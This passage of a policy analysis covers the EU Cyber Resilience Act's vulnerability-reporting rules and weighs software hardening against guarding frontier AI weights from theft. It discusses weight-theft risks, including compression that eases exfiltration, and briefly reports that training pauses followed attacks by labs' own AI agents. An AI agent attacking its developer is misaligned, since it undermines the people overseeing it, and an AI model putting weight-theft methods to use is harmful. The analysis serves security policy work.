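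The reporting duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. If a manufacturer scans its code with an AI model and finds 500 flaws that nobody has exploited, it doesn't have to report any of them to the authorities.

The Act's reporting duties take effect before its article on fines, so on a plain reading, authorities can't use the Act's fines to punish late reports until December 2027.

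### Open-source code

The Act mostly exempts open-source developers who don't make money from their software. A project doesn't become commercial just because a volunteer accepts donations that cover costs or companies contribute code or money. Selling the software usually does make it commercial, as does charging more than cost for technical support. People who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act.

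Many important open-source projects rely on an organisation, such as a foundation, to pay for servers and coordinate the work. The Act calls such an organisation an "open-source software steward" if it gives lasting support to software meant for commercial use and keeps the project viable. Individual volunteers can't be stewards. A steward must write and follow a security policy and cooperate with authorities. If it helps develop the software, it must also report exploited flaws. It must report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking the Act.

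ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards will use the platform "once applicable". This appears to mean December 2027, because the Act's article on stewards' duties takes effect then.

Manufacturers are responsible for the free and open-source code they build into their products. They must check components with care that fits the risk, for example by seeing whether a library gets regular security updates or appears in public lists of vulnerabilities. If they find a flaw in a component, they must tell its maintainer, fix the flaw in their own product, and share any fix they write with the maintainer.

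### A flaw in a router

Suppose a European company sells routers that use a volunteer's library to decompress data. The volunteer takes no money for it. On 1 February 2028 the company scans its code with an AI model and finds that a malformed message can make the library write past the end of a block of memory.

The volunteer has no duties under the Act. The company must report the flaw to the volunteer and fix its routers without delay, even if the volunteer is on holiday. Each router has to comply when it is sold, so the company must also fix any still in its warehouse before selling them. It doesn't have to tell ENISA, because there is no evidence of an attack.

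At 9 am on 10 February, a customer sends the company proof that intruders have used the flaw. The company has until 9 am on 11 February to send an early warning and until 9 am on 13 February to send more detail. It must also warn its customers. If it releases an update on 14 February, its final report is due by 28 February.

A second company's product uses the same library but never passes outside data to it, so attackers can't reach the flaw. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under the European Commission's guidance a manufacturer must report a component's flaw only if attackers have exploited it in that manufacturer's own product. The second company still has to handle the flaw and tell the volunteer. If 50 companies use and scan the library, the volunteer could get 50 reports of the same flaw, although some should include a fix.

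Some of the first company's customers bought their routers in 2026. The company must report attacks on these older routers and warn their owners, but the Act doesn't require it to repair them. The full rules apply to an older product only after a "substantial modification". A security fix usually doesn't count as one, so those rules shouldn't deter the company from repairing the routers.

### The first months of reporting

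ENISA named the national teams that would receive manufacturers' reports only on 4 September, a week before the reporting duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States* (2026). The reporting platform opened on schedule, but only for mandatory reports, according to the cyberresilienceact.eu guide. ENISA has postponed voluntary reports without setting a date, so the platform can't yet collect early warnings about flaws that nobody has exploited.

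ENISA doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received, so it is too early to tell whether the reports help. Its first report on trends and the Commission's assessment of the platform are both due by September 2028.

The reporting rules may soon change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would let a company send one report to meet its duties under six EU laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The national governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but a Council position isn't yet law. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE had complained in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that differing deadlines force companies to send updates prematurely, and it wanted a common form and common deadlines as well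 as a shared website.

In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirmed that the Act's main deadline is still 11 December 2027. Some companies want the Act cut back. *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten*, a German press release from November 2026, called for a slimmer law that would relieve mid-sized firms.

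### When AI finds more flaws than a company can fix

If a model finds hundreds of flaws in a product just before its launch, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could stop the sale. According to *Product Risks Today* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidance lets a manufacturer weigh the danger of a flaw against a genuine reason to fix it a little later. For example, a slightly later release might fix several other flaws too, or an immediate fix might take a critical system offline unnecessarily. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons on their own.

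ENISA takes a similar approach to products already in use. It wants manufacturers to decide for each flaw whether to fix it now, reduce the danger some other way, accept it for a set time or postpone the fix. It also wants them to record their reasons, name someone responsible and set a date to review the decision. Sistany proposed much the same for companies that ship products with confirmed flaws.

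ENISA recommends tools to help companies choose which flaws to fix first, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a given flaw soon. This makes sense when there are too many flaws to fix at once, but such a system learns from past attacks, which took place when writing an exploit required rare skill. If a stolen frontier model made exploits easy to write, attackers might start using flaws with low scores, and those scores would be too low until the system had learned from the new attacks.

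Companies have generally welcomed the flexibility. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, said the final guidance makes it less likely that routine security fixes will create disproportionate compliance work. This also matters for hardening, because a company that had to reassess a whole product after every fix would ship fewer fixes. But the guidance isn't binding, so a court could read the Act more strictly.

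### Paying for the damage

The Act punishes companies for breaking its rules, but it doesn't compensate their victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive entitles victims to compensation in some cases. It applies to products, including software, that go on sale or into service from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

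Under the old rules, courts judged a product as it was on the day it went on sale. Freshfields explains that manufacturers will now generally stay responsible for as long as they can update the product. A manufacturer may have to pay compensation if it could have supplied a security update but didn't, and someone is harmed as a result.

The directive also covers medical devices, which the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. A patient harmed by a hacked infusion pump could sue its manufacturer. But only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data. A hospital that cancels a week of operations because of ransomware would have to rely on its contract or other law instead to recover its losses. Organisations bear much of the cost of such attacks, so the directive only partly corrects the incentives Anderson described.

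### Evidence from Britain

Britain has had a simpler law since April 2024. Makers of connected consumer products must not use the same default password on every device. They must publish a way to report flaws and say how long they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The duty to publish a contact for reports is the easiest to check from outside. Surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that about a tenth of connected-device makers worldwide had a public policy for such reports in 2018 and roughly a third in 2024. The share was already rising before the law took effect, partly because governments had recommended the practice for years, so the law can't account for all of the increase. The surveys also include companies that don't sell in Britain. Still, most of the industry had not adopted this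 cheap and simple practice after six years of encouragement, which suggests that voluntary measures alone work slowly.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the British law has reduced break-ins. It also requires much less than the European one. If a company truthfully announces that it will provide two years of updates, the British law doesn't require a longer period.

### How soon the law could make a difference

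The Cyber Resilience Act comes late for the current generation of models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 20 months before the Act's main duties begin, and Z.ai released a comparable open-weight model in August 2026. The duties to build products securely and keep fixing them apply only to products sold after the start date. If owners replace equipment at a steady rate, the share of equipment covered equals the years since that date divided by the equipment's lifetime.

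| Lifetime of the equipment | Covered by December 2028 | Covered by December 2030 | Covered by December 2032 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 10 years | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 25 years | 4% | 12% | 20% |

The table is too pessimistic in two respects. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a new router will often fix older models that run the same code, and the law may already be changing the products that companies are designing for 2028. But the table is too optimistic about equipment that is hard to patch, because the law can require a manufacturer to provide an update but can't make a hospital install it.

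Supporters can reply that the law is meant to last beyond one generation of models. Each new model starts another race between defenders and thieves, and a law that makes manufacturers fix flaws faster would help defenders each time. The Act addresses only the time manufacturers take to release a fix, but that is most of the delay for products that update themselves.

Compliance could also turn into paperwork, a complaint the American budget office made about its own rules. Makers of ordinary products assess their own compliance, and recording a reason to postpone a repair takes much less work than making it. But the Act lets authorities test products themselves, including by buying them under a false identity and running coordinated checks on a whole category of product. An inspector with a frontier model could search a router for serious flaws and compare them with the manufacturer's records.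 How often this happens will depend on how many skilled people the authorities can hire, which the Act leaves to national governments.

### A store of reports worth stealing

When the EU was drafting the Act in 2023, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the 24-hour reporting rule. They warned that governments would hold a constantly updated collection of unfixed flaws, which hackers could steal and spy agencies could misuse. Sella Nevo says China's reporting rules feed flaws to the state's own hackers, which shows that misuse by spy agencies is a real danger.

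Under the final law, the collection includes only flaws that somebody is already exploiting, so a thief would learn mostly what another attacker already knows. The early warning can be very short, and the 72-hour notification has to give only general information about the flaw and how attackers use it. A national team may delay sharing a report if spreading it would be dangerous, and in the most sensitive cases ENISA gets only an outline at first.

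These limits protect less than they used to. Anil Madhavapeddy's AI agents found a flaw from a rough hint, and a 72-hour notification would give a thief at least that much information. A group with a stolen frontier model could then attack the same product before the manufacturer had a fix.

The Digital Omnibus would make the reporting platform a bigger target. The new entry point would build on the existing platform, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, so reports about break-ins at banks and power companies would pass through the same system. The proposal requires ENISA to take proportionate security measures, and *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that national governments would have a formal role in overseeing the platform. Keeping reports brief until a fix exists would also limit what an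 attacker could steal.

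## Whether hardening costs less than guarding the weights

A router that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements is harder to hack, but a thief could use a frontier model for more than hacking. Whether a government gets more for its money from safer software or better-guarded weights therefore depends partly on what thieves want the weights for.

### What a thief would do with the weights

Hardening reduces the value of stolen weights only for hacking. A rival developer could still use them to skip years of research and training. A government could use the model in its economy or armed forces, and a terrorist could ask it for help with a biological weapon.

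There is only indirect evidence of how much a state that steals a model would value it for hacking. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from the leading developers, is trying to make RAND's highest security level achievable. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a developer close to fully automating AI research as a primary case for that level. A model that can do such research could speed up work on its successors, so a state would want to have it or keep a rival from having it. The standard is meant to defend against operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A state that only wanted to break into water companies would hardly need to spend that much, since it already employs hackers.

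The copying of American models through their public services also suggests that thieves mainly want the models' general abilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models that six Chinese companies allegedly copied. Those companies sell AI, so they presumably wanted better products more than a hacking tool. The economic stakes are also large. IFP's proposal for a national "AI security sprint" cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI will add about $7 trillion to the world economy over a decade. Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that stolen models might put a thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be.

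Criminals probably care much more about hacking. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic wrote that AI had closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. A stolen model would therefore add more to a gang's abilities than to an intelligence agency's.

So hardening would mostly discourage theft by criminals, whom developers' current security is already meant to stop. A state would probably still want the weights for research. Once it had them, it could also use them for hacking with little extra effort, and hardening would limit the damage.

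### A comparison in months of harm

Suppose a theft gives attackers a new hacking capability L months before they could get it another way, and their attacks then do an amount of harm H each month. If better security at AI developers lowers the chance of theft by s, it saves on average:

    s × L × H

Hardening helps against everyone who has the capability, including people who downloaded it. If it cuts the harm by a fraction f over the T months in which attackers have the capability by any route, it saves:

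    f × T × H

Suppose better security for the weights lowers the chance of theft by 50 percentage points, and a theft would give attackers a six-month lead. Suppose also that attackers with the model would do H of harm per month, and that hardening prevents a fifth of it for three years. With these invented figures, guarding the weights prevents 3H of expected harm and hardening prevents 7.2H.

Hardening saves more than guarding the weights because guarding prevents only the extra months of attacks that a theft would add. With the other figures unchanged, hardening still saves more as long as it prevents over about 8% of the harm, or as long as the thief's lead is under 14.4 months.

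Expecting hardening to prevent a fifth of the harm may be optimistic. Between a fifth and a third of recent break-ins began with a software flaw. If every break-in did equal harm, hardening would have to stop at least three-fifths of these, and possibly all of them, to prevent a fifth of the total harm. Attackers with a frontier model would probably rely on flaws more, which would make that reduction easier to achieve.

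Lowering the chance of theft by 50 percentage points is also hard, because a thief needs only one developer's model. Suppose three developers have equally good models, and each has an independent 50% chance of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 87.5%. If one developer cuts its risk to 10%, that chance falls only to 77.5%, which saves 0.6H. If all three do so, it falls to about 27%, which saves 3.6H.

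The comparison also leaves out every use of the weights except hacking, though guarding the weights delays the others too. If those other uses did more than 1.4 times as much harm a month as the cyberattacks, guarding would save more than hardening even with a six-month lead.

### What would reverse the result

Modest changes to the example can make guarding the better choice.

| Change to the example | Guarding saves | Hardening saves |
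| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3H | 7.2H |
| A theft gives a 15-month lead | 7.5H | 7.2H |
| Attacks do five times as much harm in the months before defenders are ready | 15H | 7.2H |
| Hardening takes effect two years late | 3H | 2.4H |
| 60% of the harm that hardening prevents moves to other targets | 3H | 2.9H |
| A better model appears every six months, and hardening works only against the first | 18H | 7.2H |
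| A better model appears every six months, and hardening works against all of them | 18H | 25.2H |

A 15-month lead is possible if the thief takes a model before its release. Open models have recently trailed released ones by about four to seven months in hacking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models in general capability (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But developers use models internally before releasing them. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic revealed in its August risk report that its staff were heavily using an unreleased successor to Mythos 5. If someone stole such a model three months before its release, and rivals needed 12 months after the release to match it, the lead would be 15 months.

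Harm concentrated in the first months is a reason to guard the weights only if it happens because defenders aren't ready. In that case, a theft gives attackers the model while most flaws are still open, and preventing it avoids the worst period. Eric Rescorla, the engineer who doubted in 2004 that searching for flaws was worthwhile, gives some reason to expect this. In a July draft on AI security policy, he judged that the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time (ekr, 2026).

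But the early months could also be bad because attackers start with the easiest targets whenever they get a new tool. Preventing a theft would then mostly delay the damage until an open model arrived. Guarding the weights would still save only 3H over the period, while hardening in place from the start would save 12H.

With the original figures, hardening loses its whole advantage if it takes effect 21 months late. If all hardening took the 491 days that Operation Patchlight cites for hospital equipment, it would help for about 20 of the 36 months and save 4H.

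Hardening a target prevents less harm if attackers can switch to another. A ransomware gang that can't break into one hospital can attack a school instead, moving the harm there. A state that wants to disrupt a particular power grid has fewer alternatives, so hardening that grid should prevent more of the harm.

The original example understates the benefit of guarding because it counts only one theft in three years. Suppose a better model appears every six months, each adds H to the monthly harm once attackers have it, and the improved security protects all six. Guarding then prevents 3H of harm per model, or 18H in total. Hardening also prevents more harm than in the original example, because attackers keep the old capabilities as they gain new ones. They have the first model's capability for 36 months, the second's for 30 and so on, for a total of 126 months and 126H of harm. Hardening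 prevents a fifth of that, or 25.2H.

Hardening saves that much only if it works as well against the sixth model as against the first. Memory-safe code and proofs are more likely than patches to keep working against later models, which is a reason to spend more of the hardening budget on them.

### What better lab security would cost

Developers are still far from securing their weights against states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's third level, which is meant to stop criminals but not states. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed its security without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic has also said that it can't yet stop well-equipped states.

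IFP's proposal, from the team behind RAND's security levels, puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, as they run some national laboratories. Small pilot sites would come first and would be used to run models but not to train them. The figure overstates the cost of security because it includes data centres that developers need anyway, and IFP doesn't separate the extra cost of protecting them. It also covers only SL5, the highest level. SL4 should cost less, but IFP gives no estimate for it.

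Guarding the weights may cost a developer more in slower research than in buildings. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, calls SL5 "very costly" mainly because it would slow research, though its author is relaying impressions from conversations with security specialists. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, also expects tighter security to slow development. Neither AI Lab Watch nor Rosen gives a percentage for the slowdown.

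The draft standard's rules would cause delays. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to keep the most sensitive weights in "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections. All code would need testing and a digital signature before it could run in an enclave, so a researcher couldn't try out a new script immediately. Each enclave would have to fit inside one facility, and any transfer out above a set data limit would have to go on encrypted disks. A developer that trains one model across several data centres might have to carry updates between them every day or stop training that way.

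Today's AI chips also lack some of the security features the draft requires, and chip makers need years to add them. The task force wants developers, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present path, AI will be automating AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

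Recent pauses give a rough idea of how much delay developers will accept. Anthropic's November delay, which is partly for security, will last at least six weeks. In the summer, Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks (Nolan, 2026). Those earlier pauses followed attacks by the companies' own AI agents and were unrelated to theft.

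A six-week pause may hardly slow progress. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though it thought this estimate was slightly too low. Other research at the company continued during the delay. SL5 would slow that research as well, and for as long as the rules applied, so the pauses are probably a poor guide to how much SL5 would slow progress. People who think AI is advancing too fast would count some of that slowdown as a benefit.

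The same security measures may protect weights less well than they used to. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could compress weights far more than developers normally do, which makes limits on how fast data can leave less effective. They recommend marking the weights so that a developer can recognise a stolen copy. This costs little but helps only after the theft.

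### What hardening would cost

The sums requested for hardening total less than the "tens of billions" of dollars for SL5 facilities. Operation Patchlight would need $2.4 billion over three years, plus AI access with a list price of $5 billion over five years. The Great Refactor would need about $100 million.

Whether the money would be well spent depends on H, which nobody in this debate has measured. For scale, the Institute for Progress says in the Patchlight proposal that cyber incidents in American health care cost over $15 billion in 2023, or about $1.25 billion a month. If attackers with a frontier model added another $1.25 billion a month across the whole economy, hardening in the original example would save $9 billion over three years, and guarding the weights would save $3.75 billion.

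On those assumptions, Patchlight's direct funding would pay for itself if it prevented about 5% of the harm. If all the AI access were counted at full price, Patchlight would have to prevent about 16%. Security that cost $20 billion would pay for itself by preventing cyberattacks only if H were at least about $6.7 billion a month. It might still be worth buying to keep a rival state from automating its AI research.

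These sums understate the cost of hardening because they leave out most of the cost of testing and installing fixes. Patchlight would pay for tools that make some of this work easier, but not for new equipment such as infusion pumps. The sums also understate the benefit of hardening because they leave out injuries. In a survey cited in the Patchlight proposal, 17% of American hospitals said that ransomware had led to serious harm to patients.

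A firmer comparison would need developers' security budgets, the percentage by which each security level slows research, the cost of installing fixes in hospitals and power plants, and evidence of how much harm a given programme prevents. Without these, the case that hardening is cheaper depends on guesses about f and H.

### Who would pay

AI developers have reason to spend less on security than the public would want. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that plants a back door in a model for use in a war. The developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so it has little commercial reason to prevent this. A company that alone accepts slower research for better security also falls behind its competitors. Its extra security may not even protect the public much, because the thief can steal from another developer, as the three-developer example shows.

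Developers say they can't do all of this alone. When Anthropic explained the third version of its policy for managing risks as its models improve, it wrote that some measures, such as making its models highly resistant to misuse by states, would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve on its own. Keeping a state from stealing the models is probably no easier. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private background checks are enough and think developers may need the government's help to vet staff.

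Regulation could make every developer bear the cost at the same time. Another RAND study examined industries, including nuclear, chemical and health care, where oversight bodies had concluded that market forces alone would not produce adequate security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Amodei has proposed a law that would make developers assess their security risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and Lifland supports this. But an assessment costs far less than an isolated data centre, so such a law would not by itself make developers pay for SL5.

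Governments, charities and AI companies could split the cost of Patchlight. But hospitals and utilities would pay for much of the installation, and many can't afford it. A subsidy for hardening would therefore do more if it went to them as well as to the people who find flaws. Rules on lab security would put the cost on a few large companies that can better afford it.

### How each measure helps the other

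AI developers use much of the same software as everyone else, so hardening it can also protect the weights. IFP says that a leading developer can have billions of lines of code, which makes it difficult to secure. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that machine learning software and hardware were "shockingly insecure", even compared with other systems. Training tools depended on huge numbers of outside components, and the makers of some tools warned in their instructions against using them where security mattered.

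If hardening lowered the chance of theft by 10 percentage points, it would save another 0.6H in the original example, and it would also protect against the other uses of stolen weights. IFP wants DARPA to extend its work on translating old code and to start a programme of mathematical proofs for AI systems. This work could begin with the enclaves, where Thiergart and colleagues would allow only the minimum necessary software, leaving far less to repair than billions of lines of code. But better code would not stop an employee bribed by a foreign government, so it can replace only part of a developer's security.

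Guarding the weights gives defenders a longer head start on hardening. Suppose this lets them prevent 25% of the later harm instead of 20%. That would save another 1.8H whenever security prevented a theft, or 0.9H on average if security lowered the chance of theft by 50 percentage points. As in the race for a single flaw, the gain would be much smaller where fixes take a year.

Very tight security could also hinder hardening. If a model is too sensitive to leave an isolated network, outside defenders can't use it, and keeping it secret for longer gives them no head start. The developer could search open-source code for vulnerabilities on the defenders' behalf, as Anthropic already does with its own models. It could search a closed product such as an X-ray viewer only if the manufacturer provided the source code or at least a copy of the program, and someone outside would still have to write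 and install the fixes.
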